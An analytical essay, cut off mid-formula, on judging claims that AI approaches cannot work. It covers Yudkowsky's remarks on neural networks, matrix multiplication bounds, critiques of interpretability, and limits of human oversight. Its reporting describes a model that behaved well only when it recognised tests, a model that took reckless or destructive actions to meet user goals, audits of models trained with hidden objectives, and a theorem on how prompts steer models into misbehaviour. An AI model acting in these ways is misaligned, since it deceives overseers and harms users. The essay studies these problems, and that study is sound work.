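A reader has to establish what a claimant ruled out before weighing the claimant's word, and this can be surprisingly hard. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, mocked people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea. He remarked that the idea had been around for three decades with "still no general intelligence". Critics now treat this and his later posts as a serious misprediction and a reason to trust his present warnings less. Defenders reply that he never said the networks would not work, only that people had bad reasons to expect success and that such systems would be hard to make safe.

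Some of the texts support the defenders. In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky (2008) attacks the argument that an artificial network will be intelligent because the brain is a network too. He wrote that a network trained by back-propagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and compared the argument to building a flying machine with flapping wings because birds have them. His objection leaves open whether neural networks work for some other reason. In a post published just before it, he said that thirty years without success did not justify any particular conclusion. He stated the safety worry directly in a book chapter from the same year. He wrote that neural networks had become more powerful over the decades, but their users could not tell how the networks reached decisions, and he feared a future in which the powerful techniques were all unsafe.

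A post from December 2008, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", is harder to defend. It lists ways people convince themselves that they can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works, including running advanced neural networks on powerful computers. In a later discussion of the post, *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one reader objected that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that nobody understands. That reader was right, since engineers built today's language models without a theory of intelligence.

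Yudkowsky made no strict no-go claim about neural networks, but he strongly suggested that builders would need a theory first, and he was wrong about that. The worry about safety is a separate claim, which the success of neural networks does not refute. Some defenders say he may have privately expected the networks to work and kept quiet to avoid encouraging anyone. He could have published a cryptographic hash of such a prediction, a short code that reveals nothing at the time but would later let him prove what he had written. Without one, nobody can check the defenders' suggestion, and it shouldn't count in his favour.

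### What everyone knew about arithmetic

Experts can also share a mistaken belief when none of them has a theory to defend. In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert gave the example of solving n linear equations, one of the most common jobs for a computer. They wrote that every computer scientist "knew" this takes about n³ multiplications, but nobody had any idea how to begin proving it. They added that common beliefs about computation were often drastically wrong in the cases they had studied carefully.

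This one was wrong too. In the same year, 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen published a faster method, which is easiest to explain for multiplying matrices, or square grids of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the textbook method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. For 2-by-2 matrices, Strassen reduced the number of multiplications from eight to seven by doing some extra additions. A larger matrix can be cut into four blocks, and the same seven products work with blocks in place of numbers. Each block can then be cut the same way. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of this need 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, while the textbook method needs 8¹⁰, or over a billion. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives the general result, which lowers the exponent from 3 to just under 2.808. Strassen showed that the same saving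 applies to solving linear equations.

Over the next decades, researchers lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, because any method has to write down n² entries, and many experts came to believe, again without proof, that 2 was the true value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described opinions on the question as based on "a sense of how the world should be".

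*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two recent results on the exponent of matrix multiplication. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. One group also showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4, which left open whether another kind could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can get below 9/4.

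| Exponent | Status | Operations for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What everyone "knew" in 1969 | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.81 | Strassen's method, 1969 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.371 | Best known method in 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.25 | True value according to OpenAI's proof, 2026 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | What many experts expected | 10¹² |

Judged by this result, the experts were too pessimistic before Strassen and too optimistic after him. Both times they knew the subject as well as anyone, and a reader could have asked for the proof and found out that they were guessing.

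Nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the new exponent, because the result is formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts in October, none of them formalised, after a sign error was found. He therefore gives the formalised results more weight than the rest.

### Who gains if people believe it

People who make no-go claims often have a stake in them. Minsky and Papert favoured symbolic AI, a rival approach, and in their introduction they dismiss most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Yann LeCun says that models that write one token at a time are doomed, and he has long worked on world models, an alternative that learns to predict how a situation will develop. In a published dialogue, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss both the limits of mainstream AI and what should come next. In 2008,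 Yudkowsky had his own proposal for a safe AI, which required a design very different from a neural network.

People who promise success have their own incentives. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". AI companies now profit from the belief that their systems are improving quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites METR, which concluded after spending three months inside the company that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR's finding deserves more weight because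 METR does not sell the model.

Someone with a motive to dismiss a rival technique is more likely to call it impossible even when it is workable, so by Bayes' rule the statement is weaker evidence. The motive does not make the claim false, and Minsky and Papert's theorems are true whatever they thought of their rivals. A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence. Winston's complaint, for example, was about his own field. Two years later, near the height of the boom in expert systems, a panel of senior AI researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", and the market did collapse a few years afterwards.

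### Predictions with a date

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce had told the audience he was no expert on computers, and John McCarthy, a leading expert, had just called Pierce's general picture almost completely false. Muehlhauser nevertheless thinks a careful investigator at the time would have ended up closer to Pierce's view than to Minsky's.

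A forecast without a deadline is hard to prove wrong. McCarthy was later quoted as saying that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", which may have been an honest statement of ignorance but could never have counted against him. Simon's forecast about chess had a deadline, so we can tell that he was thirty years off.

It is hard to judge a critic by a no-go claim, because a claim that something will never happen can be refuted over time but not confirmed. A critic can get round this by adding a claim with a deadline, for example that no system of a certain kind will pass a certain test by 2030, even with a hundred times today's computing power. The critic is wrong if a system passes, and earns some trust if well-funded attempts fail. If Yudkowsky had made such a claim in 2008, there would be much less to argue about now.

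It also helps when people say openly that they have changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was models' progress in mathematics, from unreliable sums with four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics these models do best, since both reward persistence and combining known ideas. Readers can assess that comparison without trusting Patel.

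In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. Keeping this view makes his change of mind more credible than a complete reversal would be, though a podcaster also gains from a striking thesis.

Even good predictions take time to show which forecaster has better judgement. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose his figure is 60%. If it happens, the odds that Kokotajlo's view of AI is the better one should triple, because he gave it three times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, the odds should double in Erdil's favour, because he gave that outcome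 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. A reader who started at 50% would move only to 75% for Kokotajlo's view or 67% for Erdil's. Erdil also made smaller forecasts for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Several such forecasts, scored together, would be better evidence of his judgement than the one big question.

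## Apply the questions to interpretability

Many researchers hope to check AI models by looking inside them, because a model can give reassuring answers in a test and still behave badly later. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Critics say this cannot scale to the largest models, but they may be denying any of three goals:

- a full account of a large model, which would explain everything it can do
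- a guarantee that the model hides nothing dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive its users
- useful evidence about particular behaviours, such as whether the model recognised a safety test as a test

People easily shift from one goal to another. David Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022) argues against the field. In the discussion of it, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the argument applied only to "comprehensive reverse engineering". He wrote that one can get some signal about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger replied that one probably does need to know such things. Their disagreement was about the third goal, although the original argument was mostly about the first.

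### How sparse autoencoders grew

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Early researchers found single units in image networks that responded to one kind of thing, such as cars or wheels. Most units in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains this by superposition, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has units. For example, two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The network can still tell the concepts apart if usually only one is active at a time.

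A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of features,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. People or another model then label a feature based on the texts that activate it.

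| Date | Model studied | Features | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A one-layer model with 512 units | About 4,000 | Most had a readable meaning |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | With rebuilt activations, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute |
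| July 2024 | Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights | Over 30 million, in more than 400 autoencoders | Training took about 15% of the compute used for the larger model |

The method went from a toy model to a commercial one in seven months, but the feature counts overstate the progress. Anthropic trained autoencoders with 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 2%, 35% and 65% of those features, respectively, never became active in a large sample of text. The largest autoencoder therefore had 34 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many working ones. Claude could name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 12 million features would cover at most about 1% of them.

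Rare concepts take the most compute to find. Anthropic's researchers expected that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features. Each feature needs one weight per activation to detect the feature and another to rebuild the activation, so the autoencoder for a single layer with 10,000 activations would need 20 trillion weights. This matters most for the guarantee, because the situations that worry safety researchers are rare in ordinary text.

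### Whether a complex system has a short explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the field as a whole in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They also argue that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph. If someone could, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A shortened description would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

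A counting argument supports part of this. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 texts of that length, but there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible one-terabyte weight files. Almost no file can therefore have its own one-kilobyte description. Trained networks are far from random files, so this does not prove that they have no short description, but it makes a paragraph-length account of a whole model very implausible.

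However, no one person needs to understand the full account. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer has drawings of all of them. The answer to a particular question can also be very short, however large the model. "Did the model recognise this as a test?" can be answered with yes or no. Forecasters predict rain fairly well without following molecules, so the weather comparison supports the more modest goal of answering particular questions.

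Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this. They recommend representation engineering, which involves looking for patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he has a stake in the comparison. The method also relies on the model's internals, so their objection applies only to explaining networks from the smallest parts up.

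Krueger argues that if networks consist of simple parts that people can understand, it may be better to build a safe system from such parts, as one would repair a car. If they don't, interpreting one is like re-engineering an elephant. In the discussion, John Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to build the car, and that researchers study the elephant to learn the principles. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, added that people might be able to recognise the parts of a trained network without being able to assemble them. The history of common sense in AI supports Nanda, because training succeeded after attempts to write the rules by hand had failed. People could therefore understand some of a network even if nobody could have written it.

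Against the complexity argument, Potts (2025) says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts concludes that they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity does not discourage biologists. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain. But biology is a better precedent for the third goal than for the first two, because biologists have found many useful treatments without fully understanding a single human cell.

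The disagreement revived in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a 26,000-word post arguing that networks may be much more legible than they look. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata had re-examined a unit in an old image network that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had seen such units as evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled. He now thinks this one responds to a V shape found in both. Christopher Potts called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. One reinterpreted unit cannot settle the disagreement, but it shows how a unit can look incoherent because people have chosen the wrong labels.

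### The smallest circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's units that can produce some behaviour by itself. A small circuit is easier to study than the whole network. But finding the smallest one by trial and error is impractical, because a network of 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible subsets of ten.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that no fast method can always avoid this difficulty, assuming P ≠ NP. The basic problem is to find a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the full network on one input. This is NP-complete for plain layered networks, which are also components of transformers. It is still hard for shallow networks, and fast methods can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem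 belongs to a class that is probably harder still.

Like Blum and Rivest's theorem about training, these are worst-case results, and they cover networks that nobody would train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often disagree, or find circuits that match the network on the test data but fail elsewhere. This evidence makes the results more relevant to practice than Blum and Rivest's, but it doesn't prove that trained networks are hard cases.

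The theorem also leaves room for a lower standard. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it. It may also contain any number of useless units. One way to find such a circuit is as follows:

1. Put the units in any order. With none of them removed, the network gives the right output. With all of them removed, assume that it doesn't.
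2. Remove the first half of the list. If the output is still right, the next cut should be further down the list. If it is wrong, the next cut should be further up.
3. Keep halving the gap until two neighbouring cuts differ, so that the output is right before the removal of one particular unit and wrong after it.

The units that remain just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. For a million units, this takes about 20 checks.

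However, useless units can look essential. Suppose three units in a network add 3, 5 and −5 to a total, and the behaviour occurs when the total is between 2 and 4. Removing any one of them changes the total to 0, −2 or 8, which stops the behaviour, so all three seem necessary. But the first unit produces the behaviour alone, because the other two cancel out. A search that removes one unit at a time would never discover that the other two can be removed together. Work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to develop automated searches with provable guarantees.

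Approximate searches now run on much larger models than the first ones did. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) turned the search into an optimisation problem and applied it to a model with 13 billion weights. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search whose computation grows with L(L − 1)·d², where L is the number of places in the network under study and d is the size of the activations at each. Doubling both multiplies the computation by about 16, which is a large increase but far from exponential growth. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle to finding some circuit. It is much harder to know that the circuit is right about inputs nobody has tried, which a guarantee would require.

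### A simple probe did better

The most influential negative result on sparse autoencoders came from a team that had put a lot of work into them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether the autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared them with a linear probe, which is in effect a perceptron whose fixed tests are the model's own activations.

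The team trained the detectors on 4,046 labelled prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model comply with a harmful request. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as putting the text in capital letters.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
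|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

The researchers had expected the features to do better on new prompts, because a detector that uses a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoders had lost information the task required.

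The autoencoders were useful only for finding that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. The team then removed these differences. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues also cited other groups' poor results from using autoencoders to make models forget information and to steer their behaviour. They reduced their work on sparse autoencoders but said that others should continue some of it.

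Locatello's theorem suggests a reason, since unlabelled data alone is not enough to identify which directions are the true factors. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe its input with few active features, but the true concepts may not give the sparsest description. The probe learns the right direction from labels.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders captured 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen if a few common features account for most of the variance. On real activations, versions with partly random features did as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures of readability. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

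Other methods have also produced explanations that looked convincing until someone ran a test that could prove them wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In another case, a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared with a different data set.

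But these failures do not show that the inside of a model is unreadable. The linear probe also reads activations, and it worked with little compute. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for.

### Partial understanding and its limits

Google DeepMind's team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim, partly because the autoencoders' approximation error showed no sign of going away. The paper's main example of what to do instead comes from Anthropic.

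When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers therefore compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not work better than this single pair of prompts. The researchers understood very little of the model as a whole, yet they corrected a safety test that had stopped working. In August 2025, shortly before Sonnet 4.5 came out, Potts wrote that he still had no success story in safety to point to, and this result comes close to being one.

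In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Superposition and the errors of existing tools rule out such confidence at present, and he doubts that anyone can be so sure about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He is not very confident in this forecast, and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

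Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards. If their failures were independent, three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss one in a thousand. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might pass several checks for the same reason. A method based on activations is valuable here mainly because it may fail in different cases from a method based on answers.

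Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check that none was dangerous. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised a deeper problem, which is that a feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. Danger comes from how features work together and from what the model does in situations it has not yet met. A model might not represent a plan to seize power until it has the opportunity, in which case even a complete list of its features would not guarantee that it was safe.

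In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, using an understanding of how the transformers do it. They found that small unexplained errors added up and weakened the proofs. Nobody has proved anything similar for a commercial language model, or even stated "the model hides nothing dangerous" in a form that could be proved.

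### Who does the reading

Until recently, explaining a network took experts a lot of time. A team at DeepMind spent months on one skill in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The units they found only partly explained the skill, because performance dropped when the format of the questions changed slightly.

In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which shows how features influence one another as a model answers a prompt. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse. At two hours each, a million prompts would take about a thousand person-years.

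Attempts to write out common sense by hand ran into a similar problem and failed, because they also took too many hours of expert work. But AI models can now do much of the reading. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and tested each label by using it to predict when the unit would be active. Only about 1,000 labels, a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. So automation covered the whole network, but most of the labels were poor.

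Later methods train a language model to describe activations in words instead of analyzing units or features. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers used them to extract a secret word from a model that had learned to give hints about the word without saying it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by training the describer without correct answers. One copy of a model turns activations into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, on the assumption that a text must contain the information in the activations if it allows a good reconstruction. For example, when Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the text mentioned "rabbit" before Claude wrote the line ending in that word.

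According to Machine Herald's (2026) AI-written summary of the research, the method captures 60% to 80% of the variance for three Claude models, and this share rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If that continues, each equal gain will need several times as much training as the last. Using the method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

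Accuracy is a bigger concern than cost. The texts sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Readers can check such details against the conversation, but not statements about the model's hidden reasoning. The training rewards texts that the second copy can decode, which could include misleading ones. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

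### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can test these tools by hiding a known problem in a model and asking others to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, one group trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others also had access to its internals and training data. Amodei cites the exercise as evidence for interpretability. Some of the successful teams did use interpretability tools, but access to the training data may have mattered more.

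In a 2026 test of natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. AI auditors then tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed in more than five out of six attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 94% chance of finding the answer at least once. In practice, the attempts would probably share blind spots, and the auditors would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The planted motivation also produced many visible symptoms, which a real problem might not.

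Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. It found them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the describer does not report test recognition regardless of the input. However, tests often look different from real conversations, so the describer might be picking up those differences in the activations rather than a conclusion that Claude had reached. Experiments that change the activations and observe the behaviour, like the one on Sonnet 4.5, are better evidence.

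Companies already use interpretability evidence when they decide on releases. Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes trying out activation oracles, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a long section on the model's internals, which includes Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the features examined there included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This suggests that ignorance was not the cause, which affects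 how engineers should try to fix the problem.

### How the four arguments compare

The people who make these arguments have different stakes. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models and invests in interpretability. In April 2025 he announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The dates make these forecasts useful. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had spent years on the approach they were criticising, so their pessimism carries more weight than an outsider's.

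Anthropic's interpretability team has now moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to research that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey did not describe the old aim as impossible. Methods that read activations have become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and recent incidents need investigating.

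| Question | Complex systems | Hard circuit search | Disappointing results | Cost and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or guess? | Argument by analogy | Proof, if P ≠ NP | Measurements | Forecast |
| Does it cover practice? | Full accounts, but not specific questions | Worst-case networks and the smallest circuits | Sparse autoencoders, but not probes | Work by hand more than automated work |
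| What grows, and how fast? | Length of the explanation, at an unknown rate | Search time, exponentially with known exact methods | Approximation error remains in larger autoencoders | Features needed for rare concepts, in proportion to their rarity |
| Can missing information come from elsewhere? | Yes, from experiments on one behaviour | Not the main issue | Yes, from labels | Yes, from AI-written explanations that people can check |
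| Have varied attempts failed for a known reason? | Yes for full accounts, but the reason is only partly known | Searches often give unreliable circuits, as the theorem would suggest | Yes for autoencoders, and partly for a known reason | Automated attempts are too recent |
| How much does the claimant's word count? | Little, since Hendrycks favours a rival method | Not needed for the proof | A lot, since the critics had worked on the method | Some, since developers admit the costs of their own tools |

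Present methods cannot fully explain a large model, but nobody has shown that a full explanation is impossible. This verdict should change if an automated system describes a current commercial model well enough that engineers can replace most of the network's parts with the description and lose little performance, including on inputs that were not used to write it.

The claim that interpretability cannot guarantee safety is the best supported of the three. It would become doubtful if researchers could state the dangerous behaviour precisely and prove that increasingly large networks lack it, using resources that grew slowly with network size. If they relied on audits alone, they would have to find about 3,000 planted problems in a row to be 95% sure that their method misses fewer than one in a thousand, and real problems would have to resemble the planted ones.

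Interpretability already provides useful evidence about large models, so the claim that it cannot is wrong. Probes detect harmful requests, and changing a model's activations has exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed. Interpretability could stop being useful for future models. A sign of this would be if auditors who can read a new model's internals repeatedly do no better at finding planted problems than auditors who can only talk to it.

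## Apply the questions to human oversight

People supervise AI models mostly by rating what they produce, without looking inside them, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. Critics say this will stop working, because people cannot reliably judge work that they could neither do themselves nor follow step by step. People would end up rewarding answers that look right, and a capable model would learn to produce such answers. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it. AISI is particularly concerned about models that carry out AI research.

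People can judge some work that they could not do, because they can see the result or easily check it. Passengers who cannot fly a plane can tell whether it landed safely, and checking a school timetable for clashes is much easier than writing one. The claim that human oversight cannot scale is most plausible where people can do neither. For example, a plan for keeping a more capable future model safe may convince every reader and fail only once the model is in use.

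### A harm checker for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues from computability theory that nobody can contain a machine far more intelligent than people. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that decides whether a given program with a given input will harm people. The proof that no such checker exists repeats the argument for Rice's theorem, replacing printing the word "fire" with doing harm.

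Like that theorem, the proof rules out only a checker that is always right about all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate every possible program on every possible input. But a machine that can run any program will not necessarily run the ones that defeat the checker. An ordinary phone can also run any program, up to the limits of its memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper, as Turing remarked in a line the paper quotes. The proof would therefore make that person uncontainable too. Since it does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, it can't show that greater intelligence makes control impossible.

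The definition of containment is also very strict, because the strategy must never stop a harmless program. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would be safe but would fail the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that safety proofs work only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. This objection is serious, but it is a forecast about how much less useful the restrictions would make the system, and the theorem does not support it.

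The paper illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers, small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them all. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled even the case of programs with five states, because they had not managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled this case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable.

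### What training leaves behind

A theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, is closer to practice. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Training on human ratings reduces α, the weight of the bad source, but may not reduce it to zero. A user can then write a prompt that resembles the bad source. By Bayes' rule, each sentence of the prompt shifts the odds towards that source. If a sentence adds β to the logarithm of the odds on average, then after n sentences the odds are typically

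α/(1 − α) × e^(βn).

The odds are even when n = ln((1 − α)/α)/β.

| Initial weight of the bad source | Sentences needed if β = 1 | Sentences needed if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 14 | 138 |
| 1 in a billion | 21 | 207 |

In the middle column, an attacker therefore needs only seven more sentences if training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer. Limits on prompt length do not help much, because a model could withstand 2,000 sentences at β = 0.1 only if the bad source's initial weight were about one in 10⁸⁷. Wolf and colleagues also prove that an opening instruction to behave well gives only limited protection, and that choosing the best-behaved of several answers does not guarantee good behaviour. Prompts they constructed this way did make real models misbehave.

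The theorem assumes that each further sentence adds evidence for the bad source. This fits a model that continues text in the style it began in. A model that has learned to refuse a user's hostile text might not shift at all, and β would then be close to zero. Wolf and colleagues instead found preliminary signs that training on human ratings makes the bad source easier to distinguish, which would shorten the attack.

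This result shows that good behaviour on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about behaviour on unusual ones. It is about hostile users, so it does not show that people are unable to judge a model's work. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is even less relevant to the critics' claim. It works out the maximum reward gain from training for a given amount of change to the model. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score comes close to that limit. But the limit assumes an ideal reward, and the question here is whether people can provide a good enough one.

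### How many messages agreement takes

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long a person and an AI would need to talk before they agree. Each starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for the possible states of a task. They exchange messages until their estimates of how well the task is going differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For two parties and one task with D possible states, Nayebi proves that a number of messages in proportion to

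D + 1/(ε²δ²)

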